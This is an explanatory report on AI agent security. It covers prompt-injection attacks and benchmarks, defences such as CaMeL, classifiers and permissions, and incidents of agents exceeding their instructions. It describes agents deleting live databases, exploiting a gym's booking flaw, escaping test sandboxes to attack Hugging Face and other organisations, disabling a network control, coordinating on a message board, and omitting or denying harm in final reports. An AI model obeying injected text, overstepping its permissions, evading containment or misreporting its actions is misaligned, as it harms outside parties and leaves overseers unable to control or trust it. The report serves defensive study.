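Suppose customers can type a delivery note when they order, and the sales database stores the notes. Someone places an order and writes in the note that any AI system reading it should email the customer list to an outside address. Months later, the sales manager asks the agent why deliveries in Lyon are late. The agent queries the notes, which adds the hostile one to the conversation along with the others. If the model obeys that note, it uses its next two calls to fetch the customer list and email it. The manager may see only a sensible answer about late deliveries.

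This theft requires an agent that reads content an outsider can write, has access to private data and can send data out. Willison named the combination the "lethal trifecta" in 2025. Removing any one of the three prevents the theft. If the query tool leaves out the notes, the model never reads the instruction. If the agent can see only delivery dates, it has no customer list to send. If it has no outgoing connection, the list stays inside the company. The ability to send data out is easy to overlook, because even a tool that only opens web pages can include data in the address it requests.

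Other kinds of damage don't require private data. The Hacker News' *OpenAI's GPT-Red Automates Prompt Injection Testing to Harden GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) describes a test on an AI-run vending machine built by Andon Labs. OpenAI's automated attacker got the machine's agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new $100 item for the same price and cancel another customer's order. The attacker needed only an agent that read its text and could change prices and orders.

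### AgentDojo and the public competitions

*AgentDojo* (2024) gave researchers a common test for these attacks, with 97 realistic tasks and 629 security cases. The tasks involve simulated bank accounts, Slack messages, travel bookings and office work. Each security case pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal, and the attacker's instructions appear in text the agent reads while using its tools. According to *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026), a program decides whether the attack worked by checking the final state of the simulated accounts and the record of tool calls. Testers also measure how many of the user's tasks the agent completes, because an agent could avoid every attack by refusing to do anything.

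AgentDojo's first attacks were relatively simple, as its designers acknowledged. Public competitions have since let people invent their own attacks. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a competition in which almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models and succeeded more than 62,000 times. Indirect attacks worked far more often than direct ones.

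| Attacker's aim | Direct | Indirect |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of confidentiality | 7.8% | 29.8% |
| Prohibited content | 4.8% | 15.9% |
| Prohibited action | 4.2% | 36.8% |
| All | 5.7% | 27.1% |

Dividing total successes by total attempts gives only about 3.4%, so the averages in the table must count or weight attempts differently. Participants had to find their attacks by trial and error, which kept the raw rate low. When the organisers reran a selected set of successful attacks, they succeeded against most models in nearly every case within ten tries. The attacks also worked on o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had not been in the competition.

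*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian and colleagues, 2026) describes a later competition that focused on indirect attacks. The 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 models across 41 scenarios, and 8,648 succeeded. No model resisted every attack, and success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### One attempt and many

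A low success rate per attempt gives little protection if the attacker can keep trying. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from an earlier benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, which used very strong attacks. A single attempt against Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time. At least one attempt succeeded 33.6% of the time when the attacker made ten, and 63% of the time when the attacker made a hundred.

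If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 38% after ten attempts and 99% after a hundred. The measured rate after a hundred is much lower, probably because attacks succeed easily in some situations and hardly ever in others. Testers therefore have to measure the success rate for repeated attempts as well as for a single attempt, because the risk from a persistent attacker can't be calculated from the single-attempt rate.

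Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) uses a newer Gray Swan benchmark with 28 scenarios. Gray Swan and its partners selected 1,130 attacks that had worked on several models. The table shows how often at least one of 15 attempts succeeded.

| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
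| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

With a single attempt, the rates were 0.2% for Opus 5 and 3.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic ran this comparison and its own models did best, so the results call for some caution. But Anthropic tested its models without additional safeguards, while the other companies' public services may have included some.

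GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 were almost equal on Gray Swan's indirect attacks, which is surprising because OpenAI claims that GPT-5.6 Sol failed one-sixth as often as GPT-5.5 on a benchmark of direct injections. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 against its own automated attacker, and that training may not have carried over to attacks that people invented elsewhere. The difference between direct and indirect injection could also explain the result.

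An attacker who can adapt the text to the situation does better than one who uses a fixed list of attacks. Anthropic tested coding agents with Shade, a Gray Swan tool that improves its attacks through search, reinforcement learning and human advice. Shade first refined its attacks on older models in the same 40 scenarios, then made 200 attempts per scenario. Against Opus 5 with reasoning on, 0.56% of attempts succeeded, but at least one succeeded in 13 of the 40 scenarios, so the first figure alone greatly understates the risk.

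The risk also depends on which tools the agent has. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in one coding test, VentureBeat reported. When the same model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Opus 5 did much better in Anthropic's July test of computer use, where 0.54% of attempts succeeded, all in one of the 14 scenarios.

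Anthropic's later models seem to have kept most of this improvement. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test reported. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that the small Haiku 5.5 largely matched Anthropic's frontier models in the adaptive tests but did worse than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 on a Gray Swan benchmark, mostly in graphical computer use.

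Other developers have published less. In a comparison from mid-2026, VentureBeat found that OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5 on known attacks, and that Google published no injection results for Gemini 3.

### Whether reasoning helps

A model that reasons before each call may notice that a request for the customer list doesn't belong in a delivery note. But the model also reasons about the hostile text, and if the request looks like a necessary step in the task, the model may justify following it over a long chain of thought.

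In early experiments, reasoning for longer mostly made models more resistant to attack. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, let o1-preview and o1-mini reason for longer under several kinds of attack, without training them to resist. In many cases the share of successful attacks fell towards zero, though there were important exceptions. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (2025) reports that open reasoning models also generally resisted injection better when they had more tokens to reason with.

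A Cisco test points the same way, though its attackers repeatedly pressed the model during a conversation instead of using tool results. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* reports that turning on reasoning in xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast cut the attackers' success rate from 88.3% to 43.5%.

Anthropic's July tests are more relevant to the question because they compare the same models, as agents, with reasoning on and off. The figures are the share of attack attempts that succeeded without additional safeguards.

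| Model | Coding, off | Coding, on | Computer use, off | Computer use, on | Browser, off | Browser, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 17.44% | 7.03% | 6.21% | 7.14% | 17.8% | 31.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.29% | 0.31% | 6.04% | 2.25% | 1.01% | 0.93% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.41% | 0.56% | 0.39% | 0.54% | 4.30% | 3.70% |

Reasoning more than halved the rate of successful attacks for Opus 4.8 in coding and for Sonnet 5 in computer use. It nearly doubled the rate for Opus 4.8 in the browser, where the number of scenarios with a successful attack rose from 60 to 81 out of 129, too large a change to put down to chance. The browser attacks may have looked more like ordinary steps in the user's task, or their writers may have developed them against models with reasoning on. The other differences are small.

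The model matters much more than the reasoning setting. With reasoning on, the rate in coding fell from 7.03% for Opus 4.8 to 0.56% for Opus 5, and in the browser from 31.5% to 3.70%. A developer shouldn't count on longer reasoning as a defence unless tests with the same model and tools support it.

### Training and classifiers

OpenAI hardens its models with GPT-Red, the automated attacker from the vending-machine test. It trains GPT-Red by reinforcement learning alongside a group of defending models. GPT-Red earns a reward when an attack works, and the defenders earn one when they resist it and still finish the user's task. As the defenders improve, GPT-Red has to find new attacks. In one comparison, GPT-Red found successful indirect attacks on GPT-5.1 in more scenarios than human testers did.

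Developers can also add classifiers, which are separate models that look for signs of an attack. Anthropic runs "probes" that inspect each tool result before the model acts on it. In some products, a setting called auto mode adds a second classifier that can block dangerous tool calls. An attack on the customer database would have to get the delivery note past the probes and then the outgoing email past the second classifier.

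In coding, the probes cut the success rate of attempts against Opus 5 from 0.56% to 0.18%, but they barely helped Mythos 5, whose rate went from 0.45% to 0.41%. Auto mode did far better in the browser test, where it cut the rate for Opus 4.8 from 31.5% to 0.08% (one in 1,290) and no attack on Opus 5 succeeded.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* bases its headline on that last result, but zero successes in 129 scenarios doesn't rule out a low success rate. If attacks could succeed in 2% of all such scenarios, a random sample of 129 would still contain no success about 7% of the time. New attacks may also work where the tested ones failed. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) shows that attackers who adapt to a published defence can get past it, and Anthropic cites the paper as a reason not to rely on fixed sets of attacks.

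Even a very low success rate can matter when many agents read the same page. If hostile instructions on a web page worked 0.2% of the time and 100,000 agents read them, about 200 would obey. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

### Separating the plan from the data

A stronger defence stops untrusted text from choosing the agent's actions. Willison proposed using two models, one that plans and calls tools and another that reads untrusted content. In 2025, Debenedetti and colleagues introduced CaMeL, which builds on this idea. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes how it works.

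Suppose the manager asks for a summary of the complaints in the Lyon delivery notes, sent to the head of logistics. A planning model sees only this request and writes a short program, roughly like this:

```python
notes = query_sales_db("delivery notes for Lyon")
summary = read_untrusted("Summarise the complaints", notes)
send_email(to=head_of_logistics, body=summary)
```

An interpreter runs the program line by line. At the second line it passes the notes to a "quarantined" model, which has no tools. The hostile note may mislead this model, but the model can only return text, which the interpreter stores as `summary` without showing it to the planning model. The note can't add a call that fetches the customer list, because the planning model fixed the calls before any model read the notes.

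The hostile text could still change the data that goes into a legitimate call. If the manager had asked the agent to send the summary to an address given in the notes, an attacker could supply a false address. CaMeL therefore labels every value with its sources and with the people who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy. A simple policy for email would be

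allow send(r, v) only if r ∈ Readers(v),

where r is the recipient and v is the content. If only the firm's staff may read the summary, the interpreter refuses to send it to an outside address, however convincing the note was.

This protection doesn't depend on either model recognising an attack. If the interpreter works correctly and the policy is right, the forbidden email can't go out, however many times the attacker tries. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo. Debenedetti and colleagues reported that it completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an agent without the defence.

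The guarantee covers actions and the flow of data, but not the truth of what the agent reports. A hostile note could make the quarantined model write that Lyon has no complaints, and the head of logistics would receive a false summary. Someone also has to write the policies, and a policy that allows staff data to go to any supplier would let anyone posing as a supplier steal it. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) objects that CaMeL's plans use a restricted form of Python in which an error can change which line runs next, making it hard to prove in advance where information will flow.

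Microsoft's FIDES also controls the flow of information, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*.

### When the content has to determine the action

Critics of strict separation reply that it rules out many tasks people want agents to do. A manager may ask an agent to deal with the requests in an inbox, or a programmer may ask it to install software by following the project's instructions. In the OSWorld 2.0 expense task, an email arrives halfway through and changes what the claim should contain. A planner that fixes every step before reading anything can't do this work, because the right steps are in the untrusted text.

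AgentDojo's results may therefore understate how much separation hurts agents' performance on legitimate tasks. A newer benchmark, AgentDyn, includes more tasks of this kind. *StepGuard* (2026) describes it as testing agents on shopping, GitHub and everyday tasks that require them to change their plans and follow helpful instructions from third parties. An agent whose defence blocks every instruction in a tool result would fail such tasks even without an attacker.

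A planner can recover some of them by listing the permitted responses in advance. For a customer's email, its program might allow the agent to look up an order, draft a reply or pass the message to a colleague. The email determines which of the three happens, but it can't add a fourth. This works when the firm can foresee what customers will ask for, but even then a hostile email can trigger any action on the list. If the list included refunds, the harness would need to ask a person before paying one.

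## When agents act beyond what they were asked to do

An agent can do damage even when nobody attacks it. Suppose a sales manager asks an agent to standardize three spellings of "Lyon" in a test copy of a database. The agent misreads a settings file and connects to the live database instead. A chat model that confused the two would only write a wrong sentence, but the agent overwrites live records. When it changes "Lyon 3e" to "Lyon", the city district is lost unless the company has a backup.

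In this case, the model is mistaken about where it is working. A model can also pursue the right task by means that nobody authorised. For example, if its database account couldn't change records, it might find an administrator's password in a file and use it. Better information could prevent the first problem, but it wouldn't necessarily stop a model that already has evidence that it lacks permission.

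News reports often describe agents that act beyond their instructions as "going rogue". Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) objects that the word makes software sound human and obscures the real issues. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of such events, treats them as failures of whole systems, in which a model's behaviour combines with its credentials, tools and the authority people have given it.

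### Wrong databases and wrong units

In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted a customer's live database during a code freeze, when nobody may change the software, even though the customer had repeatedly told it to change nothing without permission. Anthropic's Claude Code deleted DataTalks.Club's live systems. A trading agent that should have sent 4 SOL, a small sum in a cryptocurrency, confused its units and sent tokens worth about $441,000. An email assistant was told only to suggest deletions, but it lost that instruction when its harness compacted the conversation, and it deleted more than 200 emails.

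Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, collected 253 reports like these and tested whether the causes given in them produce the harm. The team confirmed 244 of the reports against detailed sources, 76 of them only after correcting a number, a date or a model's name. In 199 reports, an agent's own action had caused the harm and the team could study the case without training a model.

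Most of the 199 cases were demonstrations by researchers or events during companies' own tests. Of the 72 that caused harm in ordinary use, 62 involved no attacker. The most common cause, in 23 cases, was acting on the wrong target, such as the wrong database, recipient or amount. In another 21, the agent took a consequential step that a human process would have limited or required someone to confirm. For example, coding agents published internal screenshots. Agents went beyond the scope of their task in 10 cases and broke an explicit instruction in 7.

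These counts come from public reports, so they can't measure how often agents fail. Attacks may look rarer than they are, because a company that loses data to an attacker may keep quiet, while a user who loses family photographs may well post about it.

### Rebuilding incidents with and without the cause

The team's system, ROGUE-AI, builds two simulated versions of an incident. In the first version of the Replit incident, a user asks the agent to fix a broken search feature during a code freeze. The tests recreate a table in the live site's database, so an agent that runs them to check its work erases 1,206 live records. The control version is identical except that the tests use a temporary database. A program checks whether the records survive.

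The effect of the hazard on a model M is

τ_M = Pr[h | do(H)] − Pr[h | do(¬H)],

where h is the harm, H is the hazard, and "do" means that the experimenter puts the hazard in or takes it out. Across five recent models, about half of the sessions with the shared database erased the records and none of the 15 control sessions did, so the estimate is about 0.5. The models differed, though. GPT-5.6 Luna erased nothing in 60 further sessions.

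The team built 108 such reconstructions. Depending on the model, agents caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of sessions with the hazard and in at most 1% of sessions without it. All five models caused more harm in cases without an attacker than in cases of prompt injection.

Wang and colleagues report that they reproduced the harm in 96 of the 108 reconstructions, or 89%. The five main models caused harm in 57 of these. For the other 39, the team used older or weaker models, allowed more turns or added details that the original reports had left out, so the 89% is not a failure rate for current agents. The team reproduced the $441,000 transfer, for example, only with Llama-3.1-8B, a small and much older model.

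Claude Sonnet 5.5, a newer model, also did better, causing harm in 12% of its sessions, compared with 15% to 35% for the other five models on the same 63 reconstructions. The comparison excludes 30 reconstructions in which Anthropic's safety filter returned empty replies, so it doesn't cover every kind of incident.

The team ran ten of the destructive incidents through two shipped products, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Anthropic's Claude Code, with approval prompts turned off. The agents caused no harm in 54 sessions covering nine of the incidents. In the tenth, which involved files stored on Apple's iCloud, they caused harm every time. The computer held only empty placeholders for the files, and both agents copied the placeholders and deleted the originals. The user's check wouldn't have caught the problem, because the copies matched what was on the disk.

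### Warnings, rules and safer routes

To find out why the agents failed, Wang and colleagues changed one element of a reconstruction at a time. For each model, they used the 7 to 11 cases in which it had failed most often, which is why the rates in the table are so high. Each range in the table covers the five models.

| Change | Sessions with harm |
|---|---|
| None | 85–98% |
| Irrelevant note after each tool result | 83–98% |
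| Rule restated in the user's message | 67–80% |
| Safe way to do the task available | 67–100% |
| Safe way named in the task | 17–60% |
| Note giving the hazard | 58–82% |
| Note giving the hazard and its consequence | 2.5–62% |

Most of the harm still occurred when the rule was restated. A rule against changing live data does little if the model hasn't worked out that running the tests will change that data. In 164 harmful sessions that the team examined more closely, the model never mentioned the hazard in its text before the harmful step, although an earlier tool result had shown it in 64 of them.

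The most effective note supplied the missing connection, such as the fact that the tests delete the live database. With it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused harm in 1 of 40 sessions. The other models improved less, and missing information can't explain all of their failures. The team also stopped 208 harmful sessions just before the harmful step and had the model choose again with a warning in the latest tool result. Neither that warning nor any other change reliably stopped the model in 22 of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's 49 sessions and 15 of Gemini 3.5 Flash's 49.

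A warning also requires somebody to know about the hazard in advance. The researchers had an incident report to work from, but the developer of a new sales assistant doesn't have one. For a familiar hazard, such as a command that touches the live database, the harness could detect the command automatically and block it instead of only warning the model.

Users can't rely on an agent to report the harm it causes. In 77 of 136 harmful sessions, Gemini 3.5 Flash's final message omitted or denied the harm.

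### Unauthorised means, from o1 to a gym booking

OpenAI's system card for o1 (2024) describes an early example of a model pursuing its task by unexpected means. OpenAI asked o1-preview to break into a practice machine and retrieve a piece of text, but a bug had kept the machine from starting, so the task was impossible as designed. A configuration error had left part of the test system open, and the model used it to start a new copy of the machine that printed the text. Nobody outside the test was affected. OpenAI considered the behaviour harmless, but also saw in it elements of a model acquiring resources to reach a goal.

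By 2026, ordinary requests could lead agents to act beyond what they were asked to do. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) describes an Australian man who asked his AI assistant to book a full fitness class. The assistant had access to the gym's booking system and used a security flaw to reserve places months beyond the normal limit. When he asked it to move him up a waiting list, it cancelled a stranger's reservation. He hadn't asked it to do that, but nothing in the booking system prevented it.

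### The attack on Hugging Face

The most serious case began in July 2026 in OpenAI's security tests. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents, some using GPT-5.6 Sol, on hacking exercises in sandboxes. Some of the exercises were impossible. The sandboxes were supposed to be isolated, but the agents could reach an internal software service, and through it some of them noticed agents in other sandboxes.

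According to the summary by Wang and colleagues, one agent started a message board by posting a request for help with a task it couldn't complete. Roughly 1,200 agents used the board, exchanging over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, though no person had directed them to. Hugging Face reported that over a weekend the attackers reached internal datasets and service credentials and moved through several of its internal computer clusters.

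METR (2026) investigated with Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, and concluded that the agents' reasoning pointed mainly to an interest in how the test's scoring program worked, rather than in stealing the answers. The investigators took no payment from OpenAI but used about $400,000 in free API credits. OpenAI set the period they examined, and their work didn't cover OpenAI's own investigation or earlier incidents during training.

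Wang and colleagues reconstructed only the first step, the decision to use the board. They ran 70 agents based on Claude Haiku 4.5 and gave half of them a task they couldn't finish without a decryption key that had gone to another agent. When a configuration file listed the message board, 11 of these 35 agents posted requests for their key. When the file listed a read-only service instead, none of the 70 posted anything, although the board was still running. In a larger run with an explicit rule against messaging other agents, 39 of 50 posted anyway. The rule wasn't enough to stop them, but the comparison can't show that it had no effect, because that run also mentioned scoring, which may have encouraged them to post.

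According to a Reuters report cited in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*, six independent investigators later found that OpenAI's agents had also left messages for each other on ten more websites, including a chemistry teacher's site and a university's link-shortening tool. OpenAI said it was still reviewing less serious, "spam-like" activity and had found nothing else as severe as the Hugging Face attack.

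### Real companies in practice exercises

Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken into three real organisations during security exercises. The models were looking for a hidden piece of text, the usual goal of such exercises. They had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it to them. A malicious software package from Claude Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems, according to *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, July 2026).

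The testing firm Irregular had designed exercises of this kind. *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes its test of whether a model could help a dishonest employee steal company data. The firm's engineers had invented a company name that turned out to match a real internet domain.

Anthropic attributes the incidents to Claude mistaking the real systems for part of the exercise. If so, they were partly mistakes about the target, much like confusing a test database with a live one. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* is more critical, arguing that the model kept going after its own reasoning had identified a problem. Both accounts can be true of the same attempt, since a model may start with a wrong belief and continue after seeing evidence against it.

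TechRadar's *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI ‘capture-the-flag’ testing* reports that Gemini entered three companies' systems in May, also during an exercise by Irregular with unintended internet access. According to Google, the model stopped in all three cases once it had determined that the systems were outside the test, but by then it had already entered them.

Anthropic later disclosed a fourth incident, from January. It had found the first three by having a model search 141,000 transcripts, but that search missed some tests with internet access. ITPro reports that in the January exercise, Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable, which made the task impossible.

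The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave its agents internet access and asked them to solve two hacking challenges. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute tests models under permissive conditions, with some safety filters switched off, to find out what they can do. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 122 attempts between 25 and 28 July. These actions occurred in 10 of the attempts, or about 8%, according to eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* (2026).

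One agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. The Decoder's *An AI agent went rogue during UK safety tests* describes how the agent used several fake accounts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and contacted real people to persuade them to run the code. AISI regards the deception as a by-product of the agent doing its task. The attempts failed, and AISI knows of no harm to outside parties, according to its technical paper (quoted in Willison, 2026).

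### An impossible task and a live website

In October, the research company Trajectory Labs tested how agents respond to a task they can't complete. It asked agents running Google's Gemini 4 Argon for the official answers to ten nonexistent problems from FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark, and repeatedly instructed them never to give up. The agents could use the internet, including the website of Epoch AI, which developed the benchmark.

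On 20 October, about 40 agents began looking for administrator passwords and private test records on Epoch AI's site, according to TecnoAndroid's *Gemini*. Punto Informatico's *Agenti Gemini 4 Argon possono aggirare le restrizioni* gives 80 agents for the tests. Epoch AI noticed and opened a channel for the agents to write to its staff. It also set up a decoy. In three hours it received 487 messages, some from agents posing as employees, and 36,411 requests to the decoy.

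Trajectory Labs found out by reading the agents' transcripts and told Epoch AI the next morning. The two organisations moved the experiment to a copy of the site, but by 23 October some agents had recognised the copy and reached the real site again, despite new network restrictions. TecnoAndroid describes one successful theft of credentials, which took place on a deliberately vulnerable copy. The main effects on Epoch AI were lost staff time and unwanted traffic.

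Epoch AI agreed to join further experiments from 26 October, and Trajectory Labs suspended all of its tests on 2 November. GeekWeek's *Niewinny asystent?* notes that Epoch AI hasn't independently confirmed which model was involved. Trajectory Labs never told the agents to break into anything, but it admitted that it should have obtained Epoch AI's permission before the first test and used better safeguards.

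### Faulty isolation or rewarded persistence

Many security specialists see these events mainly as failures of isolation, since an agent without internet access can't attack a company online. According to Defense One (2026), AISI's researchers wrote that internet access controls would probably have prevented their incident. Specialists quoted in Axios' *AI agents have a history of escaping tests* (2026) said it was not new for agents to leave their test environments, but they were surprised that AI companies lacked the controls to see it as it happened.

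Researchers from METR and Redwood expect that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). A model that can find flaws in other companies' software can also find them in its own sandbox.

Training may explain why the agents looked for a way out at all. The task was impossible in o1's exercise, in some of the Hugging Face tests, in Claude's January exercise and in the Trajectory Labs experiment. A rule that scores a correct answer 1 and everything else −1 favours guessing over an honest admission of failure, and it can favour a shortcut in the same way. If an unauthorised shortcut succeeds with probability g, and developers notice it with probability d and subtract a penalty c, it scores

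2g − 1 − d · c

on average, while giving up scores −1. The shortcut therefore scores better whenever 2g is greater than d · c. With a 10% chance of success and a 5% chance of detection, the penalty would have to exceed 4, four times the reward for a correct answer. A higher score for reporting an impossible task would make the shortcut less attractive without needing better detection.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google haven't published their scoring rules in enough detail to show whether their training worked like this. Trajectory Labs also explicitly told the agent to persist, so its results are weaker evidence about training than the others. Testing the explanation properly would require comparing two versions of the same model, only one of them rewarded for stopping.

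Still, isolation can't be the whole explanation. In its last experiments, Trajectory Labs put the agents in environments with no network and included a fake control that appeared to block the connection. The agents disabled it in all three complete runs. Isolation protected the outside world, but it didn't remove the behaviour. The message-board experiment supports this, since the agents posted only when the configuration listed a board, and most posted even when a rule forbade it. These results suggest that training and instructions affect how often an agent tries something unauthorised, while isolation and permissions determine how much damage it can do.

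### Permissions and what they cost

The oldest protection is to give a program only the access its task requires. A sales assistant that answers questions needs only an account that can read the database but not change it, and the password for the live system should be stored where the agent can't reach it. With these limits, the agent can't finish some jobs. It could prepare the corrected spellings of "Lyon", but a person or a second program would have to apply them.

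Wang and colleagues tested four kinds of defence, taken from incident reports or companies' fixes. They also changed many of the tests so that the same harmful action took a different form, such as moving private data to a place not on a list of forbidden locations. The table shows the combined results for the five models.

| Defence | Sessions with harm | After changing the form of the action |
|---|---|---|
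| Instructions or labels for the model | 26 of 198 (13%) | 6 of 15 (40%) |
| Limits on tools, such as narrow credentials and spending caps | 26 of 730 (4%) | 98 of 352 (28%) |
| Approval by a simulated user | 0 of 135 | Not tested |
| Tracking where data came from | 0 of 141 | 3 of 62 (5%) |

Limits on tools worked well until the same action took a different form. Many of them matched text, such as a file path, so they failed when the agent used a different path. A read-only database account doesn't have this weakness, because the database rejects every change however the agent writes the command.

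Approval stopped all of the harm, but the simulated user approved only actions that the task called for and never got tired. A busy manager might click "approve" without reading. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 482 tool calls per task in OSWorld 2.0, the test of long computer tasks. If one call in twenty needed approval and each decision took a minute, a person would spend 24 minutes approving calls for a task that takes about an hour and a half to do alone. An agent working overnight would also stop at the first request. It makes sense to reserve approval for steps that nobody can undo, such as payments, deletions and messages to outsiders.

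The effect of approval on task completion varied by model. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 26% of its tasks with approval and 40% without any defence. The other four models completed 63% to 81% with approval and 51% to 66% without, but the two sets contained different tasks, so the difference doesn't show that approval helps. Data-flow tracking seems to have hindered Luna little, since it completed 67% of the tasks with that defence.

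Limits on spending, requests and working time reduce the size of an accident more than its likelihood. A cap of $1,000 a day would have limited the $441,000 transfer to $1,000, though the agent would then need help with every larger payment. If 40 agents took part, a limit of 100 requests per agent would have cut the first day's traffic to Epoch AI's decoy from 36,411 requests to about 4,000. Time limits are harder to set when legitimate work is slow. GPT-5.6 Sol needed about 75 minutes for a typical OSWorld 2.0 task, so a one-hour limit would stop many tasks early.

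Trajectory Labs now recommends strictly isolated environments even for tests unrelated to hacking, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google perd le contrôle de ses IA Gemini*. But isolation makes tests less informative. AISI had connected its agents to the internet to measure what they could do with it, and a simulated internet may produce different results if the agents recognise it as a copy.

### Tighter controls at US banks

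The incidents also changed how companies outside the AI industry use agents. Reuters' *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (2026) reports that several large and mid-sized US banks now restrict the agents they build themselves, even though no bank has had such an incident. The report, from 23 November, relies on unnamed sources at banks and in the industry.

The banks are limiting which systems an agent can enter, which credentials it holds, how long it can run and how much work it can do. They keep passwords and activity records out of its reach so it can't alter evidence of its actions, and they separate test environments from live systems. One source said banks treat agents more like employees, with defined permissions and a record of what each one did and whether a person approved it.

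One source concluded that written instructions may not be enough to prevent unwanted actions. This fits what happened when ROGUE-AI's researchers restated the rules. Another measure is a "kill switch" that disconnects an agent and identifies any processes it has started.

Reuters gives no figures for what these controls cost. One source said the Hugging Face attack had discouraged banks from using the newest models. Shutting an agent down also stops its useful work, so banks are testing backup processes for loans, fraud detection and financial-crime reviews. A bank that has to keep staff or older software ready to take over will save less by using the agent.

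## How tool access changes the assessment of risk

When a bank takes away an agent's password for the live database, the agent becomes less dangerous even though the model hasn't changed, and giving the same model a new tool can make it more dangerous. A model therefore has no single level of dangerous capability. Any measurement applies only to the model with the tools and harness used in the test.

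If a model without tools is asked to break into a company's website, it can explain common weaknesses and write a program to exploit one, but it can't run the program to see whether it works. With a command line and a copy of the website's software, it can run the program, read the error and try again. A test without tools would miss most of this ability. Even a test with tools may miss some of it, which is why METR, after running o1-preview in its own harness, wouldn't put a confident upper limit on what the model could do.

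Models have some abilities only when they have access to tools. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain et al., 2023) describes a system that connected GPT-4 to web search, hardware manuals and a robot that handles liquids. Given an instruction such as "Synthesize ibuprofen", the system could look up a procedure, write code for the robot and notice faults in that code. It made several substances this way. No test of GPT-4 as a chatbot could have measured these abilities.

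### Counting a tool as extra training

Davidson and colleagues were apparently the first to express the value of a tool as an equivalent amount of training. They call this the compute-equivalent gain, where compute is the amount of calculation that goes into training a model:

CEG = C′ / C.

C is the compute used to train a model that is then given a tool, and C′ is the compute that would be needed to train a similar model to perform equally well without the tool. If a model with a calculator performs as well as one trained with five times the compute and no calculator, the gain, C′/C, is 5.

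The team relied on published results instead of running its own experiments, so most of its figures are lower bounds. Toolformer, the model that learned to use five tools, took about 1.5 × 10²² operations to train, and GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³. Toolformer still beat GPT-3 on tests of facts, arithmetic and dates, so on those tests its tools more than made up for a 20-fold difference in training compute.

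| Tool | Test | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer's five tools | Facts, arithmetic and dates | More than 20 | About 0.1% |
| Toolformer's five tools | Question answering | More than 7 | About 0.1% |
| Toolformer's five tools | Translation | 1 (no gain) | About 0.1% |
| WebGPT's browser | Long answers to questions | About 13 | About 0.01% |
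| WebGPT's browser, keeping the best of many answers | Truthfulness | More than 220 | About 0.02% |
| Retrieval of similar text | Predicting the next word | Up to 43 | Less than 3.3% |

The WebGPT figure of 13 compares models that learned from different numbers of browsing demonstrations, so it measures the value of practice with the browser rather than the difference between having a browser and not having one.

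The extra training was cheap. Davidson and colleagues estimate that the compute for training GPT-4 cost around $50 million, and 0.01% of that is $5,000. This figure excludes labour, such as paying people to record WebGPT's 6,000 demonstrations, but it suggests that many more organisations can afford to add a tool than to train a leading model.

The measure doesn't work when no amount of training could replace the tool. A model without database access won't learn last quarter's sales in Lyon even from a thousand times as much training, so C′ doesn't exist. Davidson and colleagues make the same point about agents, since no model can run code or browse the web on its own.

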